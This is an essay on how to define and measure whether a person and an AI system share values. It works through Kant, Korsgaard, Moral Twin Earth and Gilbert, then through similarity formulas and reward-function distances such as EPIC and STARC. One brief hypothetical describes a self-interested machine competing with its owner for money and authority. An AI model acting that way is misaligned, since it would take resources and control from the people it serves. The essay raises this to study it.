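Two agents can value the same thing for its own sake, in the same way and with the same intensity, and still be enemies. Kant gives an example in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both claimed the duchy of Milan, and Francis supposedly pledged, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Kant compares this with a satirical poem about a married couple bent on ruin, who are in marvellous harmony because whatever he wishes, she wishes too.

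Kant was arguing against people who thought the desire for happiness could be a universal moral law because everyone has it. He says that everyone following that desire would lead to extreme conflict, since each person would be pursuing a separate object, his own welfare. One person's aims may fit another's, but only by accident.

"I want Milan" leaves out who is to have it. We can make this explicit by writing $H_a(x)$ for the holdings of agent $a$ in outcome $x$. Both rulers follow the rule "maximise my own holdings":

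$$V(a, x) = H_a(x)$$

The rule is the same for both. To find out which outcome each prefers, we have to fill in the holder, and this gives two different utility functions:

$$U_{\text{Francis}}(x) = H_{\text{Francis}}(x), \qquad U_{\text{Charles}}(x) = H_{\text{Charles}}(x)$$

A third man, an adviser, wants Francis to have Milan and wants nothing for himself. His utility function is $H_{\text{Francis}}(x)$, the same as Francis's. If possession of Milan counts as 1, the three men value the possible outcomes as follows.

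| Outcome | Francis | Charles | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis holds Milan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charles holds Milan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither holds Milan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Francis and Charles are alike in character. If they exchanged thrones, each would want what the other wants now. The adviser agrees with Francis about every outcome but is unlike him in character. If the adviser became emperor, he would still want Francis to have Milan and could give it to him. We measure likeness of character by comparing the rules $V$, and agreement about outcomes by comparing the utilities $U$ that we get after filling in the holder. Two agents can score high on one measure and low on the other.

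Likeness of character and agreement can differ only when a value refers to the agent who holds it. Philosophers call such a value agent-relative, and an example is "that my children do well". An agent-neutral value, such as "that children do well", can be stated without mentioning its holder. If Francis and Charles had both cared only about peace in Italy, the rule would have given the same result whoever followed it, and likeness of character would have guaranteed agreement as long as they held the same beliefs. The adviser's loyalty could be of either kind. If he wants *his* king, whoever that is, to have Milan, he is like Charles's adviser in character but opposed to him.

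A machine could be exactly as self-interested as its owner. She cares about her own wealth, safety and influence, and the machine gives the same weights to its own. Their profiles on Schwartz's questionnaire would match, since both would see themselves in its portrait of someone who values power. But they would compete for any money or authority that only one of them could have.

Some of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues gave to language models raise the same problem. "You receive a kayak" describes a different event for each reader, whereas "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" describes the same event for everyone. If a person and a model both chose the kayak, a researcher would record agreement, even though they wanted different recipients. Researchers who measure agreement about outcomes should therefore specify who receives what.

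Self-interest need not lead to open conflict. Neighbours who look after themselves first can trade and live in peace, particularly when neither can overpower the other. But the owner should still not be reassured to hear that the machine is just like her, and the more selfish she is, the worse that news is. Even if she loves her children, a machine with the same rule might devote itself to whatever counts as its own family instead of to hers.

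Honesty can also be agent-relative. Suppose Ruth could stop a nurse from telling her uncle five lies by telling the nurse one lie herself. If her value is "that I do not lie", she will refuse, whereas a machine whose value is "that fewer lies are told" will tell the lie, though the two might have agreed in every ordinary case. Philosophers call a rule like Ruth's a deontic constraint, because it forbids an act even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind. Thomas calls the status of such constraints puzzling and supports Thomas Nagel's suggestion that they are closely connected with the relation between an agent and a victim. On that view, Ruth's honesty concerns how she treats the person she would be lying to rather than the total number of lies told.

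### Korsgaard's objection

In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Christine Korsgaard (1993) argues that it is a mistake to divide values into agent-relative and agent-neutral ones. In a summary published with a later reprint, she traces the mistake to an assumption left over from utilitarianism, that morality is meant to bring something about. Even opponents of utilitarianism tend to accept this assumption when they describe duties as limits on how we may pursue our goals. They imagine one person doing something to or for another. Korsgaard thinks that in the basic moral situation, people do something together, and that morality is about how we should relate to one another.

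For Korsgaard, the reasons that matter arise between people who can offer them to each other and accept them. They don't belong to one person alone, and they wouldn't exist without people. Suppose Ruth's ambition is to write her family's history. She would not be satisfied if a cousin wrote it, so her value looks agent-relative, meaning that it seems to give a reason only to her. But Tom can see why someone would want to write such a book, and if he takes Ruth seriously, he can treat her ambition as a reason to lend her his old letters, even if he doesn't want the book for its own sake.

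This account works best for people who deal with each other directly. It is less clear how Ruth's reasons could become reasons for a stranger who has never heard of her. The account also doesn't make it possible for Francis and Charles to both rule Milan. They could exchange reasons that each found acceptable and might reach a fair settlement, but they would still rank the outcomes differently. The distinction therefore remains useful for anyone who wants to know whether a machine would act to bring about the outcomes Ruth wants.

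Korsgaard does draw attention to whether one agent treats another's reasons as reasons, which neither $V$ nor $U$ measures. A machine could have none of Ruth's ambitions and still treat them as reasons to help her. The loyal adviser treats only Francis's reasons this way and gives no weight to Charles's.

### The same concept

Ruth thinks it is dishonest to stay silent while her uncle goes on planning his trip. An AI system that counts only false statements as dishonest could sincerely agree with her that honesty matters more than comfort, even though they disagree about which acts are dishonest.

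The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment tests whether such agents have the same concept. It adapts an older one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Putnam concluded that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid and so differs in meaning from ours. Richard Boyd suggested in 1988 that moral words get their reference in a similar way, from whatever property causally regulates how people use them. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons aimed the Moral Twin Earth argument at theories of this kind.

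Horgan and Timmons suppose that the property regulating the use of "good" is consequentialist on Earth (it concerns the results of actions) and deontological on Moral Twin Earth (it concerns duties). If an Earthling says that a comforting lie is good and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth denies it, Boyd's theory implies that they are talking about different properties and so don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons find this implausible because the speakers seem to disagree about whether to tell the lie. This suggests that they have the same concept of "good" but apply it by different standards. If so, agents can share a moral concept without sharing the values they express with it.

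The argument relies on an idea that *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2020) traces to R. M. Hare, that people can truly disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words. *Moral Kombat* rejects this idea, arguing that people can truly disagree even when they mean different things. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes other critics, who accept that the two peoples don't really disagree, even though they seem to. Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that the intuitions behind Horgan and Timmons's case are unreliable, and they defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

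Stevenson's distinction supports that last reply. If one person favours telling the lie and the other opposes it, they disagree in attitude whatever their words refer to, and only one of them can get her way at the bedside. Other philosophers say that arguments about words can be important too. Rast (2017), in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, considers two people who apply different criteria for "good" and disagree about whether capitalism is good. Alexis Burgess, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell would call this a substantial negotiation over the best use of a word. In their example, a great deal depends on whether people agree to call waterboarding torture. Rast thinks that speakers share a core meaning and argue about what the word really means, much as they might with "electron", although for many evaluative words not even experts can settle the answer.

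A language model learned the word "honest" from text, so its use of the word may depend on something slightly different from what Ruth has in mind, perhaps how candid a person sounds. On Boyd's theory, they might then only appear to agree. On Horgan and Timmons's view, they could have the same concept and disagree about what honesty requires. Researchers can compare them without settling this by describing the act itself, such as staying silent while a dying man books his flights, and asking whether each would do it.

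Differences in concepts can also mislead someone who tries to infer values from behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and much prefers the family bakery to the fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

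A common method of inferring values, called inverse reinforcement learning, makes the same mistake. It looks for the rewards $R$ that would best explain a person's path $\zeta$, on the assumption that the person understands the surroundings. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards together with the person's own simplified picture of how the surroundings work. If we call that picture $M$, their method follows the rule

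$$P(R, M \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, M) \times P(R, M)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". In words, a combination of values and beliefs becomes more probable if it would have led the person to take that path, and if it was plausible beforehand.

The researchers also worked out an upper limit on the error that the usual assumption could cause. The limit is proportional to the mismatch between the real surroundings and the person's picture of them, and to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when later rewards count for more. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this factor from 90 to 9,900. A typical error could be much smaller than the limit.

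Rane and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated walkers in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with pale squares that walkers could pass through if they noticed them. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred pink but didn't know about the passages, so it reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The usual method concluded with confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

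The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario 70% identified the walker's preference, compared with 98 or 99% in the other three. People's inferences correlated more strongly with the joint method's (0.970) than with the usual method's (0.757), but these figures come from only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that walkers might miss the passages and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information when they have it, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of it unprompted.

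Two of the simulated walkers understood the passages, but one preferred pink and the other yellow, so sharing a concept did not give them the same preference. The two who didn't understand the passages took similar paths even though they wanted opposite things. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. The maze experiment supports the narrower claim that we can misread someone's values if we ignore how they see the situation.

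### The same verdicts in changed circumstances

Changing the right circumstance would reveal many of these differences. Tom would stop insisting on candour if the uncle signed his will, and the shopkeeper would lie if he were certain nobody would find out. Alice would walk to the bakery once someone told her the building was open. This suggests a stricter criterion, on which two agents share a value if their verdicts would match in every circumstance where that value is at stake.

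We can compare two agents' values by changing one thing at a time. To find out whether someone values honesty for itself, we can consider a case where honesty isn't useful. To find out whether a value is agent-relative, we can swap the people who gain and lose. If two agents reach different verdicts, we can give them the same information and ask again. Stevenson points out that attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal because she now believes it will burn her. If the verdicts converge once both agents accept the same facts, the agents differed in belief. Stevenson doesn't expect verdicts always to converge, since two people could in principle share every belief and still have opposed attitudes. Whether a person and a machine would converge after much longer reflection is a separate question.

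Nobody can test every circumstance, so in practice a match means only that no difference has appeared yet. Even a perfect match may leave something out. A machine that contained a flawless model of Ruth as she is today, and always did what the model predicted she would do, would pass every test we could devise. On Dennett's account of valuing, it may fully share her values, because honesty would help to explain its behaviour just as it helps to explain hers. But the machine would protect honesty because Ruth does. In Tiwald's terms, its end is mediated by another person, perhaps without any concern for her.

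### Does sharing a value take a commitment?

In the senses described so far, two agents could share a value without having met. Margaret Gilbert argues that there is a stronger sense, in which people hold a value together. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) starts with individual decisions. If Sophia decides to have lunch at the Cafe Rosso and absent-mindedly walks the other way, she has made an error by her own standard, though she is free to change her mind. A joint commitment is a similar constraint that two or more people impose on themselves as one. In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to enter it, and each knows that the other has done so. When Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", they are jointly committed to dancing together.

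Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, unless they have a special understanding. Each also gains the standing to demand that the other keep to it and to rebuke the other for failing to. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait for Roberta and Marco walks away, Anna can object in a way she could not if a stranger waiting at the same spot left.

Gilbert extends this to values in a 2005 paper, which De Vecchi quotes in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue* (2015). Gilbert treats having a value as believing that something has a certain worth. People share the value collectively when they are jointly committed to believing this "as a body", which means speaking and acting together as a single believer would. Suppose Ruth's family agree that they should tell each other the truth. If her brother then deceives the uncle, Ruth can rebuke him for breaking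 the family's commitment as well as for lying.

People can also meet this criterion and seem not to share the value. The brother may have gone along with the family to keep the peace, without caring about honesty at all. Townsend, in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, reports that philosophers widely accept that Gilbert has described an important social phenomenon but agree less about what kind it is. A critic could say that the family has a policy about honesty rather than a value.

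De Vecchi draws on phenomenology, a tradition that studies experience as people live through it, to object that Gilbert treats values like any other object of belief. On Gilbert's account, she argues, a shared value could unite people no more closely than a shared opinion about the weather. Max Scheler, whose work De Vecchi relies on, thought that we grasp values by feeling them, and that some values divide people while others unite them. People can enjoy a loaf of bread together only by dividing it, which brings their interests into conflict, whereas any number of people can enjoy the beauty of a work of art without leaving less for the others. Scheler thought that worship of the holy united people most closely of all.

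Milan, in Kant's example, is like the loaf, and the two rulers would not have clashed if their shared rule had been "understand as much as I can". But Scheler's view seems too hopeful as a claim about history, since people have often fought over what they hold holy. He could answer that they fight over land and buildings, which are divisible.

De Vecchi describes several ways one person's feeling can relate to another's. Two parents who feel love for their child together share a value in the full sense, because each one's experience depends on the other's. Someone may instead sympathise with another person's feeling, or grasp it without endorsing it. In contagion, people absorb the values of their tradition and mistake them for their own discoveries. A machine that identifies Ruth's values accurately has at most grasped them. One that picked up its values from human writing seems closer to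 contagion, if it feels anything. If it feels nothing, it cannot share a value by De Vecchi's standard.

Gilbert's standard is easier for a machine to approach. An assistant can express readiness to commit, keep track of what it has agreed to and point out when its user departs from it. But Gilbert also requires a commitment of the will, and it is less clear whether an exchange of messages amounts to one. Neither party to a joint commitment may ordinarily cancel it alone, but in practice a developer who is not a party to it could retrain the assistant so that it is no longer disposed to honor the commitment.

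### Choosing a criterion

These criteria suit different purposes. Charles could predict Francis fairly well by asking what he himself would do in the same position, but he would have been foolish to let Francis negotiate for him. The adviser could negotiate for Francis without being anything like him. Someone who wants a companion may care less about outcomes than about whether the other party would feel obliged to be loyal.

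| Purpose | What matters most | What may be missing | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what the other will do | The same verdicts in changed circumstances, or an accurate picture of the other's rule, position and concepts | Any agreement about outcomes | Charles predicts Francis |
| Delegating decisions | The same object, weights and concepts in the cases that will arise | Likeness of character, and often the same reasons | The adviser negotiates for Francis |
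| Trusting the other when nobody can check | The same reasons, with the value held for itself, and steadiness when circumstances change | Identical tastes and a formal agreement | Ruth stays honest when a lie would go unnoticed, and the shopkeeper does not |
| Fellowship | A joint commitment for Gilbert, feeling together for De Vecchi, or intertwined ends for Tiwald | The same verdict on every question | Ruth's family can argue and still hold one another to the truth |

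## How can similarity of values be turned into a number?

To decide whether Tom or the machine is nearer to Ruth, we need a similarity score, a number that measures how close two value profiles are under a stated formula. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned that people are similar only in specified respects, and that reducing a profile to a single number loses information. They also held that such a number is relative, so we can use it to judge who is nearer but not how near anyone is in absolute terms. Different formulas can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders.

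### The gap on each question

The simplest approach looks at the gap between two answers to the same question. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used it to compare ten language models with respondents to the European Social Survey. If a question has $n$ possible answers, and two agents give the answers $a$ and $b$, their score on it is

$$1 - \frac{|a - b|}{n}$$

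The researcher averages these scores over all the questions. Suppose Ruth, Tom and the machine each rate how important five things are to them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

| | Friendship | Learning | Tradition | Health | Nature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Tom is two points away from Ruth on every question, so he scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. The machine's gaps are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1, which average 1.2, so it scores 1 − 1.2/5 = 0.76. The formula rates the machine as closer to Ruth than Tom is, even though Tom ranks the five things exactly as she does and the machine doesn't rank them at all.

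A score of 0.76 also sounds better than it is. The largest possible gap on a five-point scale is 4, so the score can't fall below 0.2. Two people who answered at random would differ by 1.6 points on average and score 0.68. A machine that always answers 3 would average 0.76 against someone who answered at random, and it also scores 0.76 against Ruth.

Wightman and colleagues report that Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models tended to choose the middle answer, and both are among the three models with the highest average scores. To see how much this tendency could explain, they added an imaginary model that always answers at the midpoint. They concluded that the tendency could account for part of the pattern for some groups of people, but not for the study's main findings.

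The formula also assumes that the steps on a scale are equally large, as Wightman and colleagues acknowledge. For Ruth, moving from 4 to 5 might be a much bigger step than moving from 3 to 4. The problem is worse when a questionnaire mixes scales, since one point on a scale from 0 to 10 isn't necessarily as big a step as half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

Models don't always repeat an answer, so Norhashim and Hahn repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 scenarios based on moral stories and combined the results in *Measuring Human-AI Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024). Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times and kept the most common answer. When they resampled only the people, DeepSeek V4's average score stayed between 0.608 and 0.609. When they also resampled the model's answers, which sometimes removed a question, the average ranged from 0.594 to 0.650. They concluded that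 a model's exact score means little, although the differences between groups of people were stable.

### Level, spread and shape

Cronbach and Gleser measured dissimilarity by squaring the difference between each pair of scores and adding up the results. They also separated three features of a profile: elevation (level), scatter (spread) and shape. *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), a set of workshop slides, defines elevation as the average of all the scores, scatter as how far the scores vary around that average, and shape as the pattern that remains after removing differences in elevation and scatter.

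With some algebra, we can divide the squared distance between profiles $x$ and $y$ into a part for each feature:

$$D^2 = \sum_{q}(x_q - y_q)^2 = k(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (S_x - S_y)^2 + 2S_xS_y(1-r)$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two profiles' averages, and $S$ is a profile's scatter. To find the scatter, we square each score's distance from its profile's average, add up the squares and take the square root. The correlation $r$ measures how similar the two profiles are in shape, from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for the reverse.

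| Distance from Ruth | Tom | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Due to level | 20 | 7.2 |
| Due to spread | 0 | 2.8 |
| Due to shape | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

Tom's distance from Ruth comes entirely from his lower ratings. The machine's scatter is zero, so the last term of the formula, which penalizes differences in shape, is also zero. The same is true for any agent with no priorities.

One remedy is to centre the profiles first by subtracting each agent's own average, as Schwartz suggests. Tom's profile then matches Ruth's exactly, while the machine's becomes five zeros, with a squared distance of 2.8 from hers. The per-question scores change in the same way, to 1.00 for Tom and 0.87 for the machine, so centring alone reverses the result.

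Another remedy is to use the correlation alone. *Person-Target Profiling* explains that the correlation responds only to shape, because the calculation removes differences in level and spread. Tom's correlation with Ruth is 1. The machine's correlation with her is undefined, because its spread is zero and the calculation would have to divide by it. A researcher has to decide how to handle such a case, and dropping it without comment would hide that the machine had no priorities.

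Rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the order. This avoids assuming that the steps on a scale are equal, but it also ignores the size of the gaps. Suppose one person rates benevolence 5.0, security 4.9 and power 1.0, while another rates them 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The rank correlation is 1, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.54, even though the first person rates benevolence and security almost equally and the second rates benevolence much higher than security.

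Whether level should count depends on the questions. Schwartz's argument that people act on the relative weight of their values is a good reason to remove level from ratings of importance. But suppose the five questions had asked whether a lie would be permissible in five situations, with 5 meaning "certainly" and 1 meaning "certainly not". Ruth would then accept most of the lies and Tom would reject most of them, even though they agreed about which lies were worse. Removing level from verdicts like these would leave out most of the disagreement.

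### The three measures in ValueCompass

Each formula overlooks something, so some researchers report several. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with 112 people from seven countries on 56 values drawn from Schwartz's work. The questions were about AI assistance in healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services.

Their "alignment rate" reduces every answer to agreement or disagreement with a value and then calculates an F1 score, which again depends on how well the rejections match. Suppose Ruth and the machine each reject ten of the 56 values and share five of those rejections. They give the same answer on 82% of the values, but the F1 score is 0.50. The F1 score for the values they accept would be 0.89.

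In a longer version of the study, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose the F1 score over simple accuracy because agreement and disagreement were not equally common. They also say that reducing answers to two categories loses information. For example, if the dividing line on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5, answers of 0.49 and 0.51 count as opposed, while 0.51 and 1.00 count as the same.

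The "alignment distance" restores this detail by taking the plain difference between the two answers on each value. The "alignment ranking" then lists the 56 values from the largest difference to the smallest. It produces no overall score, but it is probably the most useful of the three for finding out what a person and a machine would disagree about.

### Counting the people who are nearer

None of these numbers tells us whether the machine is near to Ruth by human standards. For this we need the human baseline, which we can now define as the share of other people who are nearer to her than the machine is:

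$$B = \frac{\text{number of people nearer to Ruth than the machine is}}{\text{number of other people compared}}$$

If $B$ is 0.30, 30% of the other people are closer to Ruth than the machine is. $B$ is 0 if the machine is closer to her than all of them are, and 1 if all of them are closer. If Tom is the only other person, $B$ is 0 by the per-question score and 1 after centring.

$B$ depends only on the order of the distances, so some arbitrary choices don't affect it. For example, if we divided each gap by 4 instead of 5, so that the score could reach zero, the machine's score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 and Tom's from 0.60 to 0.50. The machine would still be nearer, so $B$ would stay the same. Using $B$ also fits Cronbach and Gleser's advice to treat similarity as relative.

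It also helps to have Ruth fill in the questionnaire again a month later, because the distance between her two profiles shows how much of any gap between her and the machine is ordinary inconsistency. If the machine's profile is as close to her first profile as her second one is, it is about as close as the questionnaire can detect.

### Why a bland average looks close to everyone

Distance formulas favour an agent that gives average answers. Suppose people's answers to a question vary independently around a mean $\mu$ with variance $s^2$. If $X$ is Ruth's answer and $Y$ is the answer of someone chosen at random, their expected squared distance is

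$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[(X-\mu)^2] + E[(Y-\mu)^2] = 2s^2$$

because two independent deviations from the mean cancel as often as they reinforce each other. Now compare Ruth with a machine that always gives the same answer $M$:

$$E[(X-M)^2] = s^2 + (M-\mu)^2$$

If the machine's answer is exactly the mean, the last term is zero and the expected squared distance is $s^2$, half the value for a random neighbour. The machine's expected squared distance stays below the neighbour's as long as its answer is less than one standard deviation from the mean.

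With more questions, very few people are closer to Ruth than the average profile is. If the answers also follow bell curves with equal spread, and the questions are unrelated to one another, the share of people who are closer is about 35% for one question, 7% for ten and 2% for twenty. (For $k$ questions, the share is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution and $k$ degrees of freedom exceeds $\sqrt{k}/2$.) A neighbour is closer only if his departures from the average resemble hers, which is less likely to happen by chance as the number of questions grows.

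Real questions overlap, so the effect is usually weaker than this. It can also largely disappear when people are polarised. In a town where half the people answer 1 to every political question and the other half answer 5, a machine that always answers 3 is two points away from everyone, while each resident is zero points away from half the town. About half the residents are nearer to Ruth than the machine is, however many questions we ask.

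The average profile also has an advantage when similarity is measured by correlation. If two people's profiles typically correlate at $r$ because they share a common order of priorities, then under the same assumptions the average profile correlates with each of theirs at about $\sqrt{r}$. For example, if neighbours' profiles correlate at 0.50, the average profile correlates with each of them at about 0.71.

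We can test whether a machine resembles Ruth specifically by subtracting the average person's answer to each question from everyone's profile. Suppose the average answers to the five questions about importance are 4, 3, 2, 4 and 3. Ruth is then one point above the average on every question and Tom is one point below it. Their perfect correlation came entirely from an order of priorities that the whole population shares. A machine that had learned only this shared order and gave the average answers would be left with zeros, because it had learned nothing specific to Ruth.

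The same effect makes a machine look closer to a group's average than to an individual. *ValueCompass* had four people answer for each combination of country and setting, and compared the models with average human responses. By the formula above, a machine that answers at the mean has an expected squared distance of $s^2$ from one person but $s^2/4$ from the average of four. A small distance from a country's average is therefore weak evidence that a machine is close to the people who live there.

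### Putting utilities on the same scale

Questionnaires give everyone the same scale, but utilities have no natural unit or zero point. In the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, we could double every average utility and every standard deviation, or add 7 to every average, without changing any prediction. We therefore need to put two sets of utilities on a common scale before we compare them.

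The ordinary distance between two people's utilities can be a misleading measure of how similar their values are. Suppose Ruth assigns a utility of 0 to receiving a kayak, 1 to receiving a painting and 10 to a fall in global poverty. Her sister assigns 50, 52 and 70. They have the same preferences, because the sister's numbers are twice Ruth's plus 50, but the squared distance between them is 8,701. A man with exactly opposite preferences to Ruth's, with utilities of 0, −1 and −10, is at a squared distance of only 404 from her. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *STARC* to using ordinary distance to compare the goals of AI systems.

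We could normalise the utilities by setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, or by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, which is what correlation does. Either method makes Ruth's and her sister's utilities identical. But the result depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose Ruth gives −100 to an asteroid striking the Earth, 1 to the kayak and 5 to the fall in poverty, while a keen kayaker gives them −100, 5 and 1. Their utilities correlate at 0.998 because both dread the asteroid so much. If we take the asteroid off the list, the correlation drops to −1.

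Neither Ruth nor the kayaker wants the world to end, but it would be misleading to call their values nearly identical for that reason. Ignoring this agreement would be just as misleading if one of the machines we were considering did want the world to end. Researchers could report similarity separately for catastrophes and for everyday outcomes.

### Distances between reward functions

A utility function usually scores finished outcomes, but agents act over time. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the points for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in situation $s'$. As before, a discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later points count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policies are those that earn the most points.

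*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why comparing behaviour isn't enough. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, while an AI system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both go to A, so an observer would think they had the same goals. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the person's least favourite place.

Comparing the reward functions directly would reveal the difference, but two functions can also look different and lead to the same choices. One reason is that they use different scales. Another is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a favoured situation and takes it back on leaving. For example, a parent might give a child a sweet for every street closer to home and take one back for every street further away. All routes home earn the same number of extra sweets, so the child has no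 new reason to prefer one of them. Gleave and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if

$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F, \qquad \text{with } F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that changes the scale, $F$ is the shaping, and $\Phi$ assigns a bonus to each situation. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever the surroundings are like.

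Their measure, called EPIC (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores these harmless differences. It begins by converting each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')]$$

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly drawn situations and actions, and $E$ is the average over them. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, and subtracts a constant. If someone has shaped the reward, the terms $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

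EPIC then takes a sample of moves from one situation to another, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over that sample, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, uncorrelated functions about 0.71 and exactly opposed functions 1. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, two reward functions had a distance of 0.27 although they recommended the same route. One included a heavy penalty for falling off a cliff, so it favoured a longer route away from the edge when the ground was slippery.

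Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits the harm from following the wrong function. If an agent acts optimally by $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, its loss in terms of $R_A$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. The number $K$ is large when the agents often make moves that were rare in the researchers' sample. The guarantee is generous, with its factor of 16, but it does fall to zero as the distance does.

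This theory assumes that we have both reward functions, but we can't observe Ruth's directly. Gleave and colleagues concede that comparison with a true reward function is rarely possible outside benchmarks. One substitute is a proxy fitted to a large amount of data about people's choices. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.1 of Ruth's real function, and the machine's function is within 0.2 of the proxy, the machine's function is within 0.3 of Ruth's. However, it is difficult to find out how close the proxy is to Ruth's real function.

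### The result depends on the situations sampled

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat their own measure. In their maze, an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward function except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

They sampled moves in three ways. An agent that wandered at random rarely reached the distant spot, and Mirage appeared to be only 0.017 away from the true function. That made it look better than a reward function that another system had learned from preferences, which was 0.069 away. With moves from an expert agent, which went almost straight to the goal, Mirage's distance was practically zero. Only a mixture of expert and random moves, which often got round the wall and then strayed, revealed the difference, raising Mirage's distance to 0.397.

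An agent trained on Mirage earned an average total of −30.4 under the true reward function, far below the −5.2 for an agent trained on the true function itself and the −5.6 for one trained on the function learned from preferences. Comparing the functions on a sample that misses the dangerous spot therefore leads us to trust the wrong one. A questionnaire about values has the same weakness. A man who would betray his friends only for ten million pounds will give the same answers about loyalty as Ruth unless a question mentions a sum that large.

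EPIC samples widely enough to include moves that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze, because they might become possible elsewhere. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this tests a learned reward function on moves unlike any in its training, where the rewards it assigns are inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, that takes into account which moves are possible.

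Skalse and colleagues developed STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures that depends on how the world works as well as on the reward functions being compared. It removes potential shaping and one further harmless difference. To illustrate the second, suppose one function gives 10 points when a fair coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, while another gives 5 points either way. Both average 5 points, so an agent that maximises its expected total will treat them alike, and STARC counts them as equivalent. EPIC does not. If the coin were biased, the functions would no longer be equivalent under STARC.

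After this step, STARC divides each function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the distance is small, choosing by the wrong function can't make the result much worse, relative to the range of possible results, and if it is large, some choice will make the result much worse.

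Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no measure could provide the second guarantee in every environment. In a world that moved everyone to a random place whatever they did, even a machine with goals opposite to Ruth's would do no harm. STARC can provide the guarantee because it measures distance for one particular environment. That is an advantage if we want to know how a machine would act in Ruth's present circumstances, but EPIC makes fewer assumptions about where she and the machine might end up.

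Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the distance between reward functions on 49,152 pairs of functions in small random worlds. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Changing how EPIC normalised the functions and measured the final distance lowered its correlation to 0.052.

In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, their method had to estimate distances from samples. It estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent functions, although the true distance was 0. Its estimates for random and opposite functions were higher, at about 1.4 and 1.7, so the order was right. Cronbach and Gleser's warning about absolute numbers evidently applies here too.

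### Does a question measure the same thing in a person and a machine?

Every formula for comparing answers assumes that the answers mean the same thing. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance: a question must measure the same thing in each group or kind of agent that answers it. We can write an answer as

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{strength of the value} + \text{noise}$$

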